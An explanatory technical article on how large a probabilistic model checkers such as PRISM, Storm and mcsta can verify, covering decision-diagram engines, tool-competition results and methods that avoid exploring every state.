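Interval iteration doubles the values in the third column. When a model checker stores one entry per state, a thousand times as much memory lets it handle only ten more bits of state. In the 1990s, decision diagrams raised the limit for yes-or-no requirements by much more than that, so researchers tried to extend them to probabilities.

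### Decision diagrams that hold numbers

A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) is a decision diagram whose end nodes can hold any numbers, not only 0 and 1. In the earlier example with four switches, four tests were enough to pick out seven of the 16 states. If the probability of failure is 0.1 in those seven states and 0.02 in the other nine, the same four tests can lead to two end nodes, marked 0.1 and 0.02. The diagram then represents 16 probabilities with six nodes.

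If all 16 states have different probabilities, the diagram needs 16 end nodes and all 15 tests, because there is nothing to merge or delete. PRISM uses 20 bytes per node, so the diagram takes 620 bytes, while a plain array of 16 numbers takes 128. In larger models whose values are all different, a diagram takes about 40 bytes per state, five times as much as an array.

Transition matrices are usually much more regular. The tests alternate between the bits of the present state and the bits of the next one, so each node represents a block of the matrix, and the diagram stores repeated blocks only once. People tend to build models from similar components with a few different probabilities, which produces many repeated blocks. The order of the variables still affects the diagram's size. Klein, Baier and colleagues added automatic reordering to PRISM in *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model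 Checking with PRISM* (2016). In their most striking example, it cut a model's diagrams from 1,478,511 nodes to 96,718, and the time to build them from 174 seconds to two.

Reordering can't help with a list of values that are all different, and value iteration tends to produce such lists. Hahn and Hartmanns give the example of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. In their model, the device has a 1/8 probability of picking an address that is already in use. It then checks the address up to four times, and each check misses the conflict with probability 0.2. The device picks again if a check finds the conflict, and keeps the bad address if all four miss it. The table tracks the probability of ending up with a good address. It leaves out the two final states, whose values are always 1 (good address) and 0 (bad address), but the last column counts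 them.

| Round | Choosing | 4 checks left | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.99225 | 0.9716 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.784 | 7 |

By round 5 each of the seven states has its own value, so an MTBDD saves nothing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models, where the list soon contained almost as many different values as states.

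### The hybrid method

The matrix is often regular but the values usually aren't, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues stored the matrix as an MTBDD and the values in an ordinary array. In each round of value iteration, the program has to use every transition once, but the order doesn't matter, so it can follow each path through the diagram in turn. The number at the end of a path is the probability of a transition, and the branches along the path identify the two states it connects. The program multiplies the probability by the old value of the second state and adds the result to the new value of the first.

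A compact diagram often includes states that the system can never reach, sometimes many times more than the reachable ones. An array with room for every state in the diagram could be far too large, so the program labels each node with an offset and adds up the offsets along a path to get a state's position among the reachable states only. Following every path is slow, because the program goes through a shared block every time it occurs in the matrix. The program therefore replaces the nodes on one level of the diagram with small sparse matrices, which take up at most 1 MB in total.

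The array still needs an entry for every reachable state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say this is what limits the size of model their method can handle, and that attempts to compress the values had generally failed.

### The three engines compared

PRISM offers all three approaches as separate engines. The sparse engine stores the matrix and the values explicitly, the hybrid engine stores only the values explicitly, and the MTBDD engine uses diagrams for both. The journal paper compares them on a 450 MHz workstation with 1 GB of memory. Kanban is a model of a factory, Herman's protocol lets a ring of processes recover from a faulty state, and the coin protocol helps processes agree on a decision by tossing coins. A dash means the paper reports no time for that engine.

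| Model | States | Matrix in KB: sparse | Hybrid | MTBDD | Seconds per round: sparse | Hybrid | MTBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanban, 3 jobs | 58,400 | 5,459 | 866 | 48 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Kanban, 5 jobs | 2,546,432 | 296,588 | 671 | 123 | 2.85 | 3.09 | – |
| Kanban, 7 jobs | 41,644,800 | 5,441,445 | 1,033 | 186 | – | 61.9 | – |
| Herman, 15 processes | 32,768 | 168,279 | 658 | 16 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 13.2 |
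| Herman, 23 processes | 8,388,608 | 1,471,019,937 | 577 | 35 | – | 7,161 | – |
| Coin, 6 processes | 2,376,448 | 93,948 | 933 | 84 | 1.04 | 3.02 | 1.01 |
| Coin, 10 processes | 5,179,854,848 | 37,011,024 | 2,387 | 291 | – | – | 8.38 |

On the smallest Kanban model, the MTBDD engine had by far the smallest matrix but took about 1,000 times as long per round as the sparse and hybrid engines, because its diagrams for the values grew so large. The hybrid engine was almost as fast as the sparse one and could handle a model with 16 times as many states, for which the sparse matrix would have needed about 5.6 GB.

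Herman's protocol is hard to check mainly because it has so many transitions. With 23 processes, the values fit in about 67 MB, but the model has 125 billion transitions, or about 15,000 per state. The hybrid engine had to go through all of them in every round, and one round took two hours.

The coin protocol was the exception because it has few distinct probabilities and its values contain a lot of structure, so the MTBDD engine could handle more than five billion states. An array of values for that model would have taken 41 GB, far more memory than the workstation had. According to the 2002 paper, the computation took 31,255 rounds at 8.38 seconds each, which is about three days. It used the traditional stopping rule, with a relative tolerance of 10^-6, so the result had no guaranteed error bound.

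PRISM still uses the hybrid engine by default. As a rule of thumb, PRISM's manual page *Computation engines* puts the sparse engine's limit at models about ten times smaller than the hybrid engine can handle. A fourth engine, the explicit engine, doesn't build a diagram at all, which makes its time and memory easier to predict. It is often the best choice when the variables allow a huge number of combinations but the system can reach only a small fraction of them.

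Value iteration needs a number for every state, but some methods don't. Hahn and Hartmanns's program removes a state from memory once it has explored that state and every state that leads to it. It connects the removed state's predecessors directly to its successors and adjusts the probabilities so that the final answer stays the same. An MTBDD keeps track of how many predecessors each state has, which works well because these counts are small whole numbers that repeat often. In the Zeroconf model, the program never holds more than four states in explicit form, however many checks the device makes. On a model of a chemical reaction with a billion states, it held at most five, used 25 MB and took about five hours. But only the number of molecules of each kind varies in that model, so its states form a simple chain. In a model with many interacting parts, the program would have to keep more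 states in memory while it explored their predecessors.

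## How large a probabilistic model can be checked, and how has that changed since the 1990s?

In his doctoral thesis, *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems*, Parker (2002) computed a probability on a model with 7.6 billion states (about 33 bits). The highest figure in PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* is 10^10 or 10^11 states (at most 37 bits). Researchers had already reported 10^27 states in the mid-1990s, but by rounding small probabilities to zero. The record for computed probabilities has therefore risen slowly, if at all, and it depends heavily on what counts as an answer.

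The table below lists models for which a program computed numbers. The rows up to 2002 come from Parker, who tested the 2002 models himself and summarised the older work. The 2023 row comes from *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a comparison of tools called QComp 2023. In a continuous-time chain, the time spent in each state is also random. Long-run probabilities are the shares of time a system spends in each state if it runs forever. The times for 2002 are the number of rounds multiplied by the average time per round.

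| Year | Model | Type | Property | States (bits) | Engine | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | Benchmark circuit | Chain | Long-run probabilities, approximated | 10^27 (90) | MTBDD | – | – |
| 1997 | Asynchronous timed systems | Chain | Long-run probabilities | at most 30,000 (15) | MTBDD | – | – |
| 2002 | Coin protocol, 10 processes | MDP | Probability of reaching a target | 7.6 × 10^9 (33) | MTBDD | 512 MB | 7 days |
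| 2002 | Two queues in series | Continuous-time chain | Probability within a time limit | 9.8 × 10^7 (27) | MTBDD | 512 MB | 73 minutes |
| 2002 | Kanban factory, 6 jobs | Continuous-time chain | Long-run probabilities | 1.1 × 10^7 (23) | Hybrid | 512 MB | 31 hours |
| 2002 | Kanban factory, 5 jobs | Continuous-time chain | Long-run probabilities | 2.5 × 10^6 (21) | Sparse | 512 MB | 30 minutes |
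| 2023 | Navigation game | Stochastic game | Probability of reaching a target | 1.7 × 10^7 (24) | MTBDD | 8 GB | 2 minutes |
| Undated | PRISM case studies | Various | Numerical analysis | 10^10 to 10^11 (33 to 37) | MTBDD | – | – |

In 2020, Hahn and Hartmanns solved a chemical reaction model by removing states as they went. It would come third or fourth, with a billion states, though they form a simple chain.

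### The first symbolic tools

The algorithms for checking probabilities date from the 1980s, but Parker notes that few tools used them before his own. Hachtel and colleagues used multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs) to compute long-run probabilities for Markov chains derived from benchmark circuits, including one with 10^27 states. Their main difficulty was that the number of different values grew exponentially during the computation, so they set every probability below a threshold to zero, which merged many end nodes of the diagram into one.

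This makes the result hard to compare with later ones. The long-run probabilities of all states add up to 1, so with a threshold of, say, 10^-12, at most 10^12 of the 10^27 states could keep a value. Each discarded value would be tiny, but depending on the circuit, together they could make up most of the total. Parker later tried a related shortcut in PRISM, rounding all the values to a lower precision in every iteration. The diagrams didn't shrink much, and in several cases the computation never converged or converged to a wrong answer.

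Other early tools handled far smaller models or a narrower range of properties. Xie and Beerel applied MTBDDs to the timing of asynchronous systems in 1997, with at most 30,000 states. The prototype ProbVerus, from 1998 and 1999, checked a railway signalling system and a manufacturing system, but only for properties with a fixed limit on the number of steps. In 1999 Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried to solve MDPs with the simplex method, a standard optimisation technique. It performed poorly because it changes individual rows and columns of the matrix, which destroys the regularity that keeps a diagram small. Value iteration does not change the matrix, and in 2000 de Alfaro and colleagues used it on some very large, regular MDPs. The list of values again prevented them from checking larger models.

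### Parker's tests of 2002

Parker first looked at properties that a program can settle by searching sets of states, without computing any numbers. He checked whether three randomised algorithms reach a target with probability 1 under every fair policy, meaning every policy that doesn't ignore a process forever. All the tests ran on a 440 MHz workstation with 512 MB of memory. Rabin's algorithm keeps processes from using a shared resource at the same time. These are the largest versions he checked:

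| Model | States | Bits of state | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin's mutual exclusion, 10 processes | 4.7 × 10^13 | 45 | 4 | 12.8 seconds |
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | 7.6 × 10^9 | 33 | 201 | 20.4 seconds |
| Randomised dining philosophers, 4 philosophers | 8.9 × 10^6 | 23 | 9 | 80.7 seconds |

The mutual exclusion model has about five million times as many states as the philosophers model, yet it took less than a sixth of the time.

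For the coin protocol, computing a probability took far longer than proving that one equals 1. Proving that the processes reach the target with probability 1 took 20 seconds. For another property of the same model, whose probability lies between 0 and 1, PRISM needed 63,241 iterations of 9.79 seconds each, which is about a week, or some 30,000 times as long. The result had no guaranteed error bound, but no other engine could have attempted the computation, because a sparse matrix for the model would have taken 1,300 GB.

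Parker calls results like this encouraging but not typical. More often the sparse engine was far faster, and the MTBDD engine ran out of memory early. In one of his examples, a server visits several stations in turn. With 10 stations the model has 15,360 states, and one round of the calculation took 13.1 seconds with MTBDDs and 0.01 seconds with a sparse matrix. With 12 stations it has 73,728 states, and the MTBDD engine ran out of memory, although on the same workstation it had handled 100,000 times as many states in the coin protocol.

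To find the cause, Parker counted the different values in the list after each round. In a Kanban model with 4,600 states, the count quickly reached 4,600, the worst possible case. In a FireWire model with more than 200,000 states, in which connected devices use random choices to decide which is in charge, the count stayed below six. In a small version of the coin protocol, with 1,040 states, it levelled off at about 130. His explanation is that randomised algorithms make only a few simple random choices, such as tossing a coin, so most of the transition probabilities in their models are exactly 1.

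A world model with probabilities estimated from data would probably contain many different numbers. If so, it would behave more like the Kanban model than the coin protocol, and the MTBDD engine's figures would be a poor guide to whether anyone could check it.

The hybrid engine's limits are more predictable. On the 512 MB workstation, it could handle models of up to 11 million states, compared with 2.5 million for the sparse engine. On a shared machine with 1 GB, the limits were 41 million and 7 million. The Kanban model with five jobs needed 59,805 KB in the hybrid engine. The matrix took up only 123 KB of that, and the lists of values took up nearly all the rest.

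### How old is PRISM's guidance?

According to PRISM, its default hybrid engine can usually handle up to 10^7 to 10^8 states on a typical PC, while its MTBDD engine has handled 10^10 or 10^11 states in some case studies. If these figures were recent, they would suggest that the limits had barely risen in two decades.

The page is undated, however, and may describe older computers. It cites Parker's thesis and a 2003 paper for details of variable ordering, and its range for the hybrid engine fits the 41 million states that Parker reached with 1 GB. With four arrays of 8-byte values, 10^8 states need 3.2 GB, which is well within the memory of an ordinary laptop today. The guidance is therefore weak evidence of a standstill, and it probably understates what the hybrid engine can now do.

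Parker measured about 24 bytes per state for the hybrid engine on the Kanban models. One of the computers in QComp 2023 had 128 GB of memory, 250 times as much as Parker's workstation. At the same rate, it could hold the values for roughly five billion states. That is a gain of eight bits, but still fewer than the 7.6 billion states that the MTBDD engine handled in 2002 on a model that suited it. This estimate covers only memory, and each round would also take much longer.

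### Keeping the model on disk

Disks hold far more than main memory, so several researchers have stored the matrix on disk, but reading it from there is slow. At ten transitions per state, the matrix for a model with 10^10 states takes up 1.24 TB. Value iteration must read the whole matrix in every round, which takes about ten minutes on a drive that reads 2 GB per second. A thousand rounds would take a week, and the 63,241 rounds of the coin protocol would take more than a year.

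In *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) reduce the amount of data read from disk by dividing the state space into partitions. Their program explores the model one partition at a time and stores each partition on disk in a form similar to a sparse matrix. It then runs a version of value iteration that also handles one partition at a time. It can update the states in a partition many times before loading the next, which helps most when few transitions lead from one partition to another. For continuous-time Markov chains, *Distributed Disk-Based Solution of Very Large Markov Chains* reduces all the computations to matrix-vector products and presents algorithms for computing these from disk on one or several computers.

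The tool mcsta now includes both partitioning and a simpler method, memory-mapped files, which let the operating system move data between disk and memory as needed. It normally uses memory-mapped files, according to Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*. To use partitioning, the user has to supply a formula, specific to each model, that assigns its states to partitions. When mcsta's developer tuned it for speed in the 2019 comparison, he switched off the disk methods for the smaller models.

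### The competitions of 2019 and 2020

That comparison, QComp 2019, was the first competition for tools of this kind, and nine took part. The organisers chose 100 problems, each pairing a model of fixed size with one property. There were 36 Markov chains, half of them in continuous time, and 36 MDPs. Another 20 were Markov automata, which are MDPs with random delays, and the other eight were probabilistic timed automata, which are MDPs with clocks. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory, and its answer had to be within 0.1% of a reference value.

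These conditions tested speed and reliability rather than the largest model a tool could check. Parker's week-long computation took about 340 times as long as the time limit, although on a much slower computer. The organisers also chose the problems from participants' wish lists, which favoured models that at least one tool was expected to solve well. The success rates therefore can't be generalised to all models.

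Three of the general-purpose model checkers, ePMC, mcsta and Storm, had 58 problems in common. PRISM supported 43 of these. The participants could submit two sets of instructions, one with a tool's default settings and one tuned to each problem:

| Tool | Solved out of 58, default | Solved out of 58, tuned | Solved out of 43, default | Solved out of 43, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePMC | 35 | 35 | 28 | 28 |
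| mcsta | 40 | 40 | 31 | 31 |
| PRISM | – | – | 39 | 41 |
| Storm | 45 | 53 | 37 | 43 |

Storm went from solving 37 of the 43 shared problems to solving all of them, mostly because its developers picked the best engine for each one. Hahn and colleagues point out that the developers had to try every engine beforehand to do this, which ordinary users can't be expected to do.

Some failures had nothing to do with model size. PRISM stops with an error if a computation hasn't settled after 10,000 rounds, a limit that would have ended the coin protocol run less than a sixth of the way through. On a small MDP known to make value iteration stop too early, ePMC, mcsta and Storm all returned wrong answers with their default settings, while PRISM reached its limit on rounds and reported an error.

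The organisers of QComp 2020 kept the same problems but split the contest into six tracks with different standards of correctness. The strictest track required exact answers, while the most lenient only required answers to be close to the true value most of the time. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that Storm was the only one of the nine tools with suitable methods for all six tracks.

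### What stops Storm

Hensel and colleagues, who develop Storm, also ran seven configurations of it on 96 of the QComp problems. They kept the limits of 30 minutes and 12 GB but used a faster computer. The sparse engine is Storm's default, and its hybrid engine differs from PRISM's engine of the same name. The "merged states" configuration uses decision diagrams to combine states with equivalent behaviour, then solves the smaller model. The sound configuration uses methods with guaranteed error bounds, the exact one computes with fractions instead of rounded decimals, and the automatic one chooses which engine to use.

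| Configuration | Solved | Not supported | Out of time | Out of memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 67 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Decision diagrams only | 40 | 42 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Merged states | 59 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Sound | 73 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Exact | 43 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| Automatic | 84 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Memory was the most common obstacle. Of the 23 problems that the sparse engine failed to solve, 16 exceeded the memory limit and three exceeded the time limit, so a faster processor alone would have solved few of them. With ten transitions per state, a sparse matrix and one list of values for 90 million states would fill the 12 GB, and a program needs more memory while it builds the model.

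Choosing the right method helped more than any single engine did. The automatic configuration solved 11 more problems than the sparse engine. Running all seven configurations side by side and taking the fastest correct answer would have solved 87 of the 96 problems. No configuration solved the other nine.

The table also shows progress on soundness. In 2002 PRISM's largest computation came with no guarantee, whereas by 2020 Storm's sound configuration solved as many problems as its ordinary one. The comparison slightly favours the sound methods, because Hensel and colleagues set their precision to 10^-3 and left the ordinary methods at their default tolerance of 10^-6. If the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round, reaching 10^-3 takes half as many rounds as reaching 10^-6. The sound configuration also gave two wrong answers. According to the paper, wrong answers in these tests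 came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic or from algorithms that lack guarantees.

Only the exact configuration was never wrong, but it solved 43 problems and ran out of memory on 27. Exact fractions need more and more digits as a computation goes on, and the usual approximate methods no longer apply. An exact answer is the most convincing kind for a safety proof, but it is available for the smallest share of these problems.

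### Faster construction and richer models

A tool with a sparse engine has to build a model's state space before it can compute any probabilities. QComp 2023 timed this step separately on a computer with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. No tool built 25 of the 229 problems, either because they took more than 30 minutes or because no tool supported them. Storm's sparse engine built 202 of the remaining 204. An experimental parallel engine in the tool Momba was on average 9.1 times as fast as its own single-core version and was faster than every other engine on the larger models, but it timed out on five problems that the single-core version completed. These results don't cover the work of computing probabilities once a model is built.

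Andriushchenko and colleagues write that most current research on probabilistic verification goes into more complex models and properties. This may partly explain why state counts have received less attention. Their 2023 report covers 19 tools in ten categories. Several of them can now check requirements on long-run averages, or find policies that balance several goals at once. PRISM also accepts probabilities given as ranges, such as 0.85 to 0.95, and computes the worst case over all values in those ranges. This matters when the probabilities are estimates, because a small change in them can greatly change the best policy for an MDP.

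The report describes tool support as still "in its infancy" for two kinds of model that are important for AI, stochastic games and partially observable MDPs. A stochastic game is an MDP with several players who may have conflicting aims, such as a robot and an attacker. In the simplest version, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. The competition gave each tool one processor core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes per game. The table shows results for PRISM-games and Tempest, which stop when the values have almost stopped changing, and for PET, which guarantees an error of at most 10^-6.

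| Game | States | PRISM-games with decision diagrams | Tempest | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, largest version | 17,052,941 | 111 seconds | out of time | out of time |
| Investors, largest version | 14,569,251 | 63 seconds | 171 seconds | out of time |
| Investors, next version | 4,058,751 | 19 seconds | 40 seconds | 153 seconds |
| ManyMec, largest version | 75,002 | out of time | 99 seconds | out of time |

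The largest game solved with a guaranteed error had about four million states (22 bits). Two of the three tools could not solve ManyMec, which contains many groups of states in which play can go on forever, even when it had fewer than 100,000 states. Games in which the players move at the same time are even harder, because a program has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every round.

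Some of the differences between tools come from how well they are programmed. PET and an extension of PRISM-games both use interval iteration, are written in Java and build their models with the same code. On one game with 1.4 million states, PET finished in 57.5 seconds, while the extension ran out of time. Better engineering could therefore raise the limits somewhat even without new algorithms.

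In a partially observable MDP, the controller can't see the current state and has to act on observations such as sensor readings. A robot's sensors might show only that it is next to a door. The robot can track the probability of each position, and this list of probabilities, called a belief, takes the place of the state. But even a robot with two possible positions has infinitely many beliefs, because the probability of the first position can be any number from 0 to 1. Some of the central problems for these models have no algorithm that solves every case, so the tools compute bounds instead.

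One way to get a bound is to consider only beliefs on a grid, such as those whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/n. The number n is the resolution of the grid. For a robot that could be in any of k positions, the number of such beliefs is the number of ways to share out n units of probability among k positions:

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

With 16 positions, this formula gives the following numbers:

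| Resolution n | Beliefs on the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 136 |
| 5 | 15,504 |
| 11 | 7,726,160 |

Observations usually rule out some of the positions, so a tool may need far fewer beliefs than this. Even so, a model with 16 states can turn into one with millions before the program computes any probabilities. In the QComp 2023 tests, each tool had 32 GB of memory and one hour. On a small grid-world problem, PRISM ran out of time or memory at resolutions above 11. On a different problem, in which a vehicle has to manage its fuel, Storm ran out of memory at resolutions above 5. The third tool, PAYNT, searches directly for controllers with a small memory, and timed out when that memory had more than five states. According to the report, these were brief demonstrations with default settings, and tuning typically improves the results.

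## Which methods avoid visiting every state, and what do they give up?

Most of the computations in the previous section needed memory for every reachable state, but several other methods don't. Some still produce exact answers or guaranteed bounds, but they save much work only on models with the right structure. Others work on almost any model, but they either give answers that are only probably correct or bound the true value from only one side.

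### Merging states that behave alike

Forty copies of the message sender have 3^40 states (63 bits) if the model records each sender's condition. But if the senders are identical and the requirement is about how many messages are lost, the model only has to record how many senders are still sending, how many have delivered their message and how many have lost it. Forty senders can be divided among three conditions in 42 × 41 / 2 = 861 ways, so the model shrinks to less than ten bits.

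A program can merge two states in this way if they are bisimilar, meaning that the requirement doesn't distinguish between them and both have the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. Merging them doesn't change the probability of meeting any requirement written in the usual temporal logics. But *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) points out that realistic Markov chains often have few bisimilar states.

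For example, suppose each of the 40 senders has a slightly different probability of losing its message. The model then has to record which senders are still sending, but for the finished ones it needs only the number of lost messages. There are 2^40 sets of senders that could still be sending, and an average of 21 possible numbers of lost messages for each set, which makes about 2.3 × 10^13 states. A world model learned from data would probably have the same problem.

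Abstraction can merge states that are only roughly alike, but it then gives a range instead of a single answer. Suppose each sender loses its message with a probability between 0.02 and 0.021 per attempt, and still retries with probability 0.08. A program can treat the senders as identical and allow any value in that range at each attempt, which brings the model back to 861 states. Each sender eventually loses its message with probability between 0.02/0.92 and 0.021/0.92, so the probability of losing at least one of the 40 messages is between 58.5% and 60.3%. This proves that the system meets a limit of 61%, but not whether it meets a limit of 60%. To find out, the program would have to split the senders into smaller groups with narrower ranges.

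### Shortcuts through a Markov chain

A program can also remove states that have no effect on the requirement. In the Zeroconf model from an earlier section, a device that has picked an address already in use keeps it with probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, because all four checks must miss the conflict. If we only want to know whether the device ends up with a good address, a single step can replace the checks. From the choosing state, that step leads to a good address with probability 0.875, to a bad one with probability 0.125 × 0.0016 = 0.0002, and back to choosing with probability 0.1248. This reduces the model from seven states to three without changing the probability of a good address, which is 0.875/0.8752, or about 0.99977.

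Matsumoto and colleagues extend such shortcuts to more complicated requirements, such as "every request is eventually answered". Their program translates the requirement into an automaton, a small transition system that reads the events of a run. Here the automaton needs only two positions, one for when a request is waiting and one for when none is. A request followed by an answer leads to the same position as an answer alone, so the program can replace the two steps with just the answer. It can't replace an answer followed by a request with just the request, because that would hide the moment when no request was waiting. The requirement depends on whether such moments keep recurring.

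The largest model in the tests describes a circuit built from unreliable gates. Shortcutting cut it from 18,826,082 states to 7,879,952, and cut the total time for one requirement from 1,065 seconds to 494. Merging bisimilar states took 1,058 seconds, so it saved almost no time. Shortcutting saves only about 1.3 bits of state, and the prototype must read a list of all the states before it can remove any. The prototype also handles only Markov chains, so it doesn't apply to models with choices.

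Shortcuts can make a model harder to solve, because removing a state with many transitions in and out means connecting every predecessor to every successor. In a model of a leader-election protocol, removing 17 of 4,244 states raised the number of transitions to process from 5,268 to 132,103 and the total time from 0.04 seconds to 0.44. The paper's largest speed-up over Storm, about 18-fold, came from changes other than shortcutting, such as giving Storm a model with fewer labels. On that requirement, Storm took 6.74 seconds and the new tool took 0.37, or 0.34 with shortcutting switched off.

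Path abstraction is a similar operation that works on a whole set of states at once. It replaces all the routes through the set with direct transitions from where a run enters to where it leaves. Researchers proposed it in 2010 as a way to solve a Markov chain in parts, divided according to its loops, but they didn't prove that this always gives the same result as solving the whole chain at once. Hartmanns and Modderman (2025) proved that it does in *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited*. They also showed that the parts don't have to follow the loops and can be any sets of states that contain no goal states.

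### Exploring only the states that matter

If a system has almost no chance of reaching a region of its state space, that region can hardly affect the answer. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, use this to check MDPs without building the whole model. Their program keeps a lower and an upper value for each state, as interval iteration does, but only updates the states that it visits:

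1. Assume that every state has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. Only the target (both values 1) and the dead end (both values 0) are different.
2. Simulate a run from the starting state until it reaches the target or the dead end. In each state, take the action with the highest upper value.
3. Go back along the run and update both values of each action taken, using the weighted average of its successors' values.
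4. Repeat until the two values for the starting state differ by less than the required precision.

The program tests the most promising option by choosing the action with the highest upper value. If the action isn't as good as it looked, its upper value falls and another action takes its place. States that the program never visits keep the values 0 and 1, so they take up no memory.

As in interval iteration, the upper values can get stuck in groups of states where a policy can circle forever. Searching the whole model for these groups in advance would give up the advantage of Brázdil and colleagues' method, so their program looks for them when a simulated run goes on too long, and merges each one it finds.

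They compared the program with PRISM's sparse engine. These are some of the results for their version that usually performed best, which moves to the successor with the widest gap between its two values instead of picking one at random:

| Model | States | PRISM, seconds | Partial exploration, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless network, small | 345,000 | 7.35 | 0.48 |
| Wireless network, large | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.43 |
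| Zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 3.89 |
| FireWire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 7.90 |
| Mars rover | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 2.41 |

On average, the program visited about a thousandth of the states. The larger wireless model took no longer to solve than the smaller one, although it had nearly 15 times as many states. The program also guaranteed the precision of its results, which PRISM's traditional stopping rule does not. However, PRISM could solve all of these models too, so the tests show that partial exploration saved time, but not how large a model it can handle.

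Rare transitions can slow the method down. When the program picked successors at random, it took 10.9 seconds on the rover model with one setting of the model's probabilities and 67.3 seconds with another, because runs seldom reached some of the states that mattered. Picking the successor with the widest gap largely avoided this slowdown.

In *Of Cores* (2019), Křetínský and Meggendorfer generalized the idea. A core is a set of states that the system is very unlikely ever to leave, whichever policy it follows. If the probability of leaving is at most 0.000001, the states outside the core can change the probability of reaching a target by at most that much, no matter how many there are. The same core can therefore be used for several targets.

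Partial exploration needs most of the probability to be concentrated in a few states, and not every model has such a small core. Suppose a system begins by tossing 60 fair coins, and its later behavior depends on every result. The tosses lead to 2^60 equally likely states, and a program using this method would have to visit 99.9999% of them to get the gap below 0.000001.

### Solving a model in pieces

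When a large model consists of smaller parts connected in sequence, a program can solve each part separately. It reduces each part to a small table that gives, for each entrance, the probability of leaving by each exit. For example, suppose a message must pass through ten relays that each behave like the message sender and pass the message on with probability 0.978. The program only has to analyse one relay, because all ten are the same, and the message gets through with probability 0.978^10, or about 0.80. By Hartmanns and Modderman's theorem, this method works for any Markov chain, even if later parts can send a run back to earlier ones.

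String diagrams of MDPs apply this to models with choices. A diagram shows each part as a box with entrances and exits, and connects the exits of one box to the entrances of others. The difficulty is that the best action inside a box can depend on what comes after it. Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left door with probability 0.9 or by the right door with probability 0.95, and otherwise breaks down:

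| Chance of success beyond the left door | Beyond the right door | Overall, going left | Overall, going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.855 |

A program that analyses the room in isolation can't determine which door is better, so it has to keep both options. In a room with many exits and choices, the list of options worth keeping can become very long.

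The relays and rooms act one after another, so their state counts add. State explosion usually comes from parts that run at the same time, because their state counts multiply. For such systems, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that one part meets its requirement as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way, and then prove that the surroundings do. This works well if a simple assumption is enough, but if the parts influence one another at every step, the assumption may have to be almost as complicated as the system.

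### Policies learned from small instances

Many huge models come from a short description with a parameter, such as the number of processes in a protocol. In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) solve one or a few small versions exactly and generalize the best policies to larger versions. Their program collects the best action for each state that the system can reach under the best policy, then trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state's variables. The tree consists of tests such as "is x greater than 0?", so it also gives an action for states that didn't exist in the small versions.

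In one example, a system must pass through k blocks, and the best policy is to take action b if x is greater than 0 and action a otherwise. The program learns this rule from the version with k = 1, and the rule remains the best policy for every k. With k = 10^15, an ordinary list of actions would have about 2 × 10^15 entries, while the decision tree for this rule has a single test.

The learned policy was close to the best one in 13 of 21 test cases. The table shows some successes and failures, and results from a method that simulates many random policies. Storm had an hour of processor time and 8 GB of memory. CSMA is a protocol for sharing a network channel.

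| Model | Aim | Size | Best possible (Storm) | Learned policy | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Highest probability | 21,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | runs too long |
| Mars rover | Highest probability | 55,000 | unknown | 0.20 | runs too long |
| CSMA, some station sends | Lowest probability | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| CSMA, all stations send | Highest probability | 3 stations | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
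| CSMA, all stations send | Highest probability | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| CSMA, all stations send | Highest probability | 6 stations | unknown | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Pac-Man, crash | Lowest probability | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learned policy fails when the best decisions depend on something the small versions don't contain. A policy has to take every station into account to get all their messages through, but the tree can only test the variables of stations in the small versions. In the Pac-Man model, a policy for avoiding the ghosts for a few steps doesn't help with surviving longer. The method also failed on the rover model when only its probabilities changed, because the tree tests state variables, which don't include the probabilities.

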